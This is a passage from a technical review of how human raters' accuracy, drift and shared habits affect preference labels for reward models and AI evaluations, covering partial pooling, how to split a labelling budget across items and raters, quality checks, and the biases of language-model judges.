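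Liu and colleagues also used the PRISM dataset, with 42,306 comparisons. They sorted its raters into 14 groups and its prompts into 22 topics, so each β describes a group rather than a person. After training on 5,000 selected comparisons, each reward model picked the best of two to four responses, and the team looked up the scores people had given its picks. They tested two settings, which differed in how many queries the algorithm chose at once. Choosing both pairs and groups gave averages of 69.7 and 69.8 out of 100, compared with 68.7 and 69.3 for random selection. Choosing only the groups scored 0.6 points higher than random selection in one setting and 0.2 lower in the other.

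The advantage of choosing both was statistically significant but small. The experiment compared ways of selecting data, so it didn't measure the value of a per-rater reward model. It also provides little evidence about choosing raters in real life, because people in PRISM scored the responses in their own conversations, so the dataset generally has no real answer from a different group to the same query.

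The estimates of β are also open to doubt. To fix the scale, the team set every group's β to 1 on one topic. Fixing a single value would have been enough, so fixing the other 13 assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic. In a simulation, the method still performed well when the team added random errors to the β values used for selection, but those errors were all overestimates.

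### Accuracy that varies over time

A rater's accuracy can also change within a day. Suppose Ana is right 90 percent of the time when fresh and 70 percent of the time when tired, and spends half her hours in each state. The savings formula applies to one rater in two states as it does to two raters. Here 2p − 1 averages 0.6 with a variance of 0.04, so knowing which labels come from which state reduces the number needed by a factor of 1 + 0.04/0.36, or 1.11, a saving of about 10 percent.

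Mou and colleagues built a method that tracks such changes for deferral systems, which decide whether an AI classifier or a human expert should handle each case. These systems usually learn one fixed rule from the expert's average accuracy. Mou and colleagues instead use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current case and whether the expert was right the last time the system checked. When the expert seems to be doing badly, the classifier handles more cases.

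The team tested the method on image sorting with simulated experts, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real crowd workers. The combined accuracy of classifier and expert was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with a fixed rule. When the team replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest was not statistically significant.

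Nearly all of the gain came from the pattern over time that the network had learned in training. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The replay is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the team had derived each worker's pattern from the same 200 answers that it later replayed. A developer can't know in advance that a rater's attention will fail at a particular point tomorrow, unless it fails at that point every day. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added at most about 0.6 points for the worker whose accuracy varied most.

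The method also requires knowing whether the expert was right, which is rarely possible with preferences. A developer could instead let β drift from day to day, as Uto's version of the many-facet Rasch model does for severity. Mou and colleagues warn that records of a person's correctness over time could also be used to monitor individual workers.

### Partial pooling

Each refinement spreads the same labels over more parameters. With 14 groups and 22 topics, PRISM's training data provide only about 110 comparisons for each β. A developer can often check far fewer labels than that for an individual rater. If a rater is right 80 percent of the time, an estimate of their accuracy from 25 checked labels has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/25), or 0.08. That is nearly as large as the difference between the two kinds of rater in the screened pool.

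Estimation errors of this size can make weighting worse than a simple majority vote. They add noise to the weights, which lowers the strength per label from q to q²/(q + v), where v is the variance of the estimates of 2p − 1. In the screened pool, v is 0.02 with 25 checks per rater, so the strength is 0.25/0.52, or 0.48, compared with 0.7², or 0.49, for a majority vote. By this approximation, a developer would need about 50 checks per rater for weighting to match a majority vote.

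Partial pooling is a compromise between one accuracy for everybody and a separate one for each rater. It moves each rater's estimate towards the average of the pool:

estimate = w × rater's own rate + (1 − w) × pool average

w = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance)

In the screened pool, the variance between raters is 0.0025 and the sampling variance with 25 checks is 0.005, so w is one third. The pool averages 85 percent, so a rater who got 19 of 25 checks right, or 76 percent, has an estimated accuracy of 82 percent. In the pool of perfect raters and guessers, w is about 0.88, because the raters differ far more than they would by chance.

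| Pool | Accuracies known | Raw estimates from 25 checks | Partially pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% always right, 70% guessing | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Half right 90% of the time, half 80% | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The figures are strengths relative to a majority vote. Partial pooling removes the loss in the screened pool, but there was almost nothing to gain there. In the mixed pool, 25 checks are plenty with or without partial pooling. The method therefore protects a developer who doesn't know how unequal the raters are. It requires estimating the variance between raters, which takes a reasonable number of them.

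The same idea works for preferences. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes reward models that learn a small set of reward functions from everyone's labels and then give each rater a few weights on them. One function might reward brevity and another caution. Ben and Ana would have different weights, but labels from both would help train the brevity function. A new rater needs only a few weights, and Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to fit them. When standards drift, a developer can keep the functions and refit only the weights.

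This describes Ben better than a low β does, because it can represent someone who consistently wants something else. But if new raters care about a quality that none of the shared functions captures, no choice of weights will represent it. Freedman's demonstration used simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so it shows that the procedure can run, but not how well it fits real raters.

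### Minority views and shared habits

All models that estimate accuracy from agreement treat the consensus as the truth. If a rater matches it on only 30 percent of pairs, Dawid and Skene's method gives that rater a weight of log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B. A Bradley-Terry model that doesn't allow a rater's β to be negative would give the rater's votes no weight. Both methods make the final labels look more unanimous than the raters were.

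Repeating some queries would distinguish Ben from a careless rater with the same agreement rate, but whether to down-weight him still depends on whose preferences the developer wants to learn. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat this as the central statistical problem. A developer has to choose between estimating an average reward, one for each subgroup, one for each person or some robust combination, and then find out whether sparse and conflicting comparisons can identify it. Most of these options require knowing who made each comparison, because anonymous comparisons can't show whether a group is divided.

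Shared habits are a more serious problem for agreement-based models because they can reverse the ranking of raters. Suppose Ana always picks the better response, while Ben and Cal always pick the shorter one, and the shorter one is better in 60 percent of pairs. Ben and Cal agree on every pair, so Dawid and Skene's loop estimates their accuracy at 100 percent and Ana's at 60 percent, when the true figures are the other way round. More pairs would make the model more confident in these wrong estimates.

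Confusion matrices don't help here, because length isn't one of the labels. A model with a separate length slope for each rater can represent the habit, but it can't show whether the average slope is a bias or a reasonable preference. The same goes for a one-sided reaction to the wording of a prompt. Checking raters against answers from another source avoids the circularity if that source doesn't share the habit.

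If a developer compares per-rater and pooled reward models by how well they predict further real labels from the same raters, the per-rater model can score higher by learning that one person tends to click on the left, which doesn't improve the reward. A fairer test would train both models on the same labels and score them against labels from experts or new raters, chosen to match the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn. The developer could then reduce the number of labels for the per-rater model until it did no better than the pooled one. The number of labels saved, minus any used to measure the raters, would be the value of knowing which rater gave each label.

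## Planning data collection around rater variation

A developer who can afford 9,000 labels could have one rater judge each of 9,000 pairs of responses, or nine raters judge each of 1,000 pairs. Suppose each label is wrong 16 percent of the time, the rate that agreement in the InstructGPT project would imply. Suppose also that errors are independent and that the labels on a pair all come from different raters. The best split then depends on what the labels are for:

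| Pairs × labels per pair | Value for training a reward model, in single labels | Chance of ranking the better of two systems first | Chance that the majority is wrong about a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 × 1 | 9,000 | 99.5% | 16% |
| 3,000 × 3 | 6,430 | 97% | 7% |
| 1,800 × 5 | 5,000 | 94% | 3% |
| 1,000 × 9 | 3,460 | 89% | 0.7% |

The ranking column is calculated for a system that gives the better response to 52 percent of prompts. Nine labels per pair correct nearly every labelling mistake, but with only 1,000 prompts, the win rate would typically be off by 1.6 points by chance, almost as much as the system's 2-point lead over 50 percent. With 9,000 prompts, labelling errors shrink the apparent lead to 1.4 points, but the typical chance error is only 0.5 points.

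The training column is based on the assumption that the reward model's features don't fully explain people's preferences, so preferences on each pair differ somewhat from what the features predict. If the variance of these differences is a quarter of the noise variance in one label, collecting K labels per pair makes the whole set worth 9,000 × 1.25/(1 + 0.25K) labels from pairs labeled once each. Repeats would reduce this number less if the features explained more.

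Of the three aims, only certifying single items, such as the answers in a test set, favours repeated ratings. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the best allocation depends on the aim, and cites a result that, for some binary comparisons, it can be better to spend a large budget on new items than on relabelling.

Expensive items change the answer for ranking. If a new prompt costs as much as c labels, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

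labels per prompt = √(c × variance between labels on one pair / variance between pairs)

The ratio of variances is about 1.16 here, so it is worth collecting about two labels per prompt when a prompt costs as much as four labels, and about five when an expert writes the prompt and it costs as much as 25 labels.

### Simulations of the trade-off

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated this choice for tests that compare AI systems with human ratings. They fitted distributions to real ratings and drew K human responses for each of N items. System A drew responses from the same distribution as the raters, and system B drew from a slightly distorted one. They counted a test as large enough if it detected A's advantage at the usual 5 percent significance level.

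When the test measured how far each system's average score was from the human average, 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. With a fixed budget, adding raters per item instead of adding items improved the test, in some cases up to 100 raters per item. When the test instead counted the items on which each system came closer to the raters, more items with fewer raters each worked better. A small error in an item's human average always changes the distances, but it often doesn't change which system is closer.

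Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They compared accuracy, which checks whether a system matches the most common human answer, with total variation, which compares the full spread of answers. With system B's distribution made up of 30 percent noise, these were the smallest budgets that worked and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result:

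| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from this work that one to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough. That advice suits a developer who wants to capture the range of opinion, but one or two raters per item worked best for matching the majority answer on all three datasets.

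Even for measuring the range of opinion, the largest numbers of raters are hard to apply directly to real evaluations. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 raters per item covers only about eight items. Eight can be enough in the simulation because system B's answers don't follow the raters' distribution more closely than system A's on any item. Real systems each do better on some prompts, so eight prompts would be a poor guide to the rest. Each simulated system also gave K responses per item, so raising K averaged out randomness in the systems as well as in the raters. A developer could reduce the randomness in the systems by sampling more responses, without hiring more raters.

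Both simulations treat ratings as independent of who gave them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead resampled real ratings and kept track of the raters. In the toxicity data, the same group of raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500 when the metric was accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 when it was the error in average ratings.

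The fivefold increase could really be anywhere from twofold to tenfold, because the team tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. Their method also drew 20 comments with replacement from each batch of 20, which leaves only about 13 different comments and could by itself account for up to about a doubling. On the DICES data, where all 123 raters had judged every conversation, tracking raters weakened the results but left the required budget unchanged for seven of eight measures.

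Some developers want a model to predict how people's answers will split. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), Kohli trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with 100 labels per item. About ten labels per item gave most of the available improvement in predicting the split, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. On safety labels with only two categories, three labels per item gave 90 percent of the improvement in predicting the split. Kohli varied only the number of labels per item, so these figures don't show whether the money would have been better spent on labeling new items.

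### Safeguards and their costs

None of these calculations can use a project's own error rates unless the developer collects data that reveal them. The main safeguards are:

| Safeguard | Error it detects or limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap items across raters | Disagreement, but not errors that raters share | One extra label per pair |
| Hidden repeats | Slips and unsettled opinions | One extra label per repeat |
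| Old items rescored later | Drift, including drift that all raters share | One extra label per pair each time |
| Separate random order for each rater | Fatigue or drift that looks like a difference between items | Almost nothing |
| Limits on session length | Fatigue | Scheduling, and any paid breaks |
| Labelling the same item close in time | Drift that looks like disagreement | Scheduling, and a risk that raters confer |
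| Stored rater identities and timestamps | None alone, but the other checks depend on them | Storage and protection of raters' privacy |

Suppose 40 raters share 100,000 pairs, with each pair labeled once. A minimal set of checks could start with 1,000 pairs chosen at random. For each of these, the original rater judges the pair again after doing other work, and a different rater judges it once, which adds 2,000 labels in total. If raters agree with each other about 73 percent of the time and with themselves about 68 to 80 percent, the developer can estimate each rate to within about 3 percentage points. The gap between the two rates, which measures lasting disagreement, has a margin of about 4 points. The 1,000 repeats are enough to describe the pool, but each rater would have only about 25 of them, too few to rank individuals.

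Rescoring 500 of these pairs halfway through the project and again at the end adds 1,000 labels. If raters change 32 percent of their answers between rounds, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each round has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 7 percentage points in how often they choose the longer response. Because the pairs are a random sample, an ordinary paired test works without the correction that Donoghue and Sgammato recommend when rare scores are oversampled.

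The minimal set therefore takes 3,000 extra labels, or 3 percent of the planned number. The effective overhead is slightly lower because the extra labels can also help train the reward model. All the margins assume that pairs are independent, so they would be wider if the 40 raters had strong habits.

The same checks would take 30 percent of the labels in a 10,000-label project, because the number of checks needed for a given precision does not depend on the project's size. Starting with 300 pairs and rescoring 150 of them twice would reduce that to 9 percent. The margins of error on the agreement rates would then be about 5 points, and the developer could reliably detect only shifts of about 13 points or more in the preference for length.

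Shorter sessions may cost more than all the extra labels. Two paid 15-minute breaks in a day with six hours of labelling add about 8 percent to the wage bill. The majority formula implies that the breaks recover their cost if they lower the average error rate from 16 percent to about 14.6 percent. A developer could try schedules with and without the breaks on randomly chosen raters before adopting one.

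It works best if raters label the same pair on the same day but separately, so that they can't confer, as the Setswana students may have done. Rescoring should still happen weeks later, since its purpose is to find drift.

### Replacing some raters with models

A language model can label 100,000 pairs quickly and without tiring, but it may apply a different standard than people do. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine models with human raters on a questionnaire about hateful comments. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The researchers used the many-facet Rasch model and fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from people's answers.

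All nine models were more likely than the median person to rate comments as hateful. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be less likely to do so. A constant difference in severity is easy to correct, but other differences varied with the content. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly than their general severity predicted, but mostly applied the labels for dehumanisation, violence and genocide more narrowly. All nine were also more likely to rate comments targeting Muslims as hateful than their ratings of other comments predicted.

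Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the severity of the four least capable of the nine models. For GPT-OSS 120B, it almost halved the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers.

The models also used some answer scales badly. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between the five options were out of order, so some options were never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. Yet the models agreed well with one another on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. The disordered thresholds are only limited evidence that the models differ from people, because the dataset's creators had reduced the same three questions to two options to make the scale work for human raters.

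### Consistent labels with a shared error

A model's weights are the same for every query, so repeated queries average out only the randomness in how it produces an answer. If the weights and prompt together favour long answers, that preference will affect every label in a set of 100,000. For estimating the value of length, those labels are like 100,000 from one very consistent person.

Messing found that repeating calls to the same AI judge does little to reduce variance in the average score. Three AI judges rated the safety of 141 responses under several wordings of the instructions. Randomness between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance in the average score. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the instructions had little effect on average,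 but judges reacted differently to it, which accounted for 12.4 percent.

Larger samples can then make the results misleading. Messing also had AI judges score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. When one judge with one prompt scored 2,000 matches, the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time. With 100 matches, the interval was wide enough to be reasonably reliable. This test understates the problem for a developer who wants to know what people prefer, because its target was an average of AI judgments.

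Using several judges helps more than having each judge repeat its ratings. In the safety study, Messing projected that three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. Using five prompts and eight repeats per judge would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost of the single judge and prompt. But all nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study leaned the same way on comments about Muslims, so a panel of them would lean that way too.

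Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, explain that a model with 95 percent accuracy can still bias a result if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose two systems each give the better answer to half of the prompts, and one of them writes longer answers. If a model judging the pairs is wrong on 5 percent of them, always in favour of the longer answer, the system with longer answers wins 55 percent of the comparisons.

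Human labels on a random sample of the same pairs can correct such errors. The developer estimates the average difference between the model's labels and people's, then subtracts it from the model's result. With plentiful model labels and the best weighting, this reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the model's label and a person's. If both responses are equally likely to win, r = 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which the model and the person agree.

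In Messing's Arena data, a single judge using a five-point scale agreed with human voters on 67.0 percent of matches, which by this formula would save about 12 percent of the human labels. The average of three judges and five prompts agreed on 72.5 percent, which would save about 20 percent. If people err on 16 percent of pairs, even a model that was always right would agree with them only 84 percent of the time and would save 46 percent.

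These savings apply to estimating an average, such as a win rate, and don't make the model's verdict on any single pair safe to use. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using models as raters at all where experts' disagreement is itself meaningful or where judgments depend on cultural understanding.
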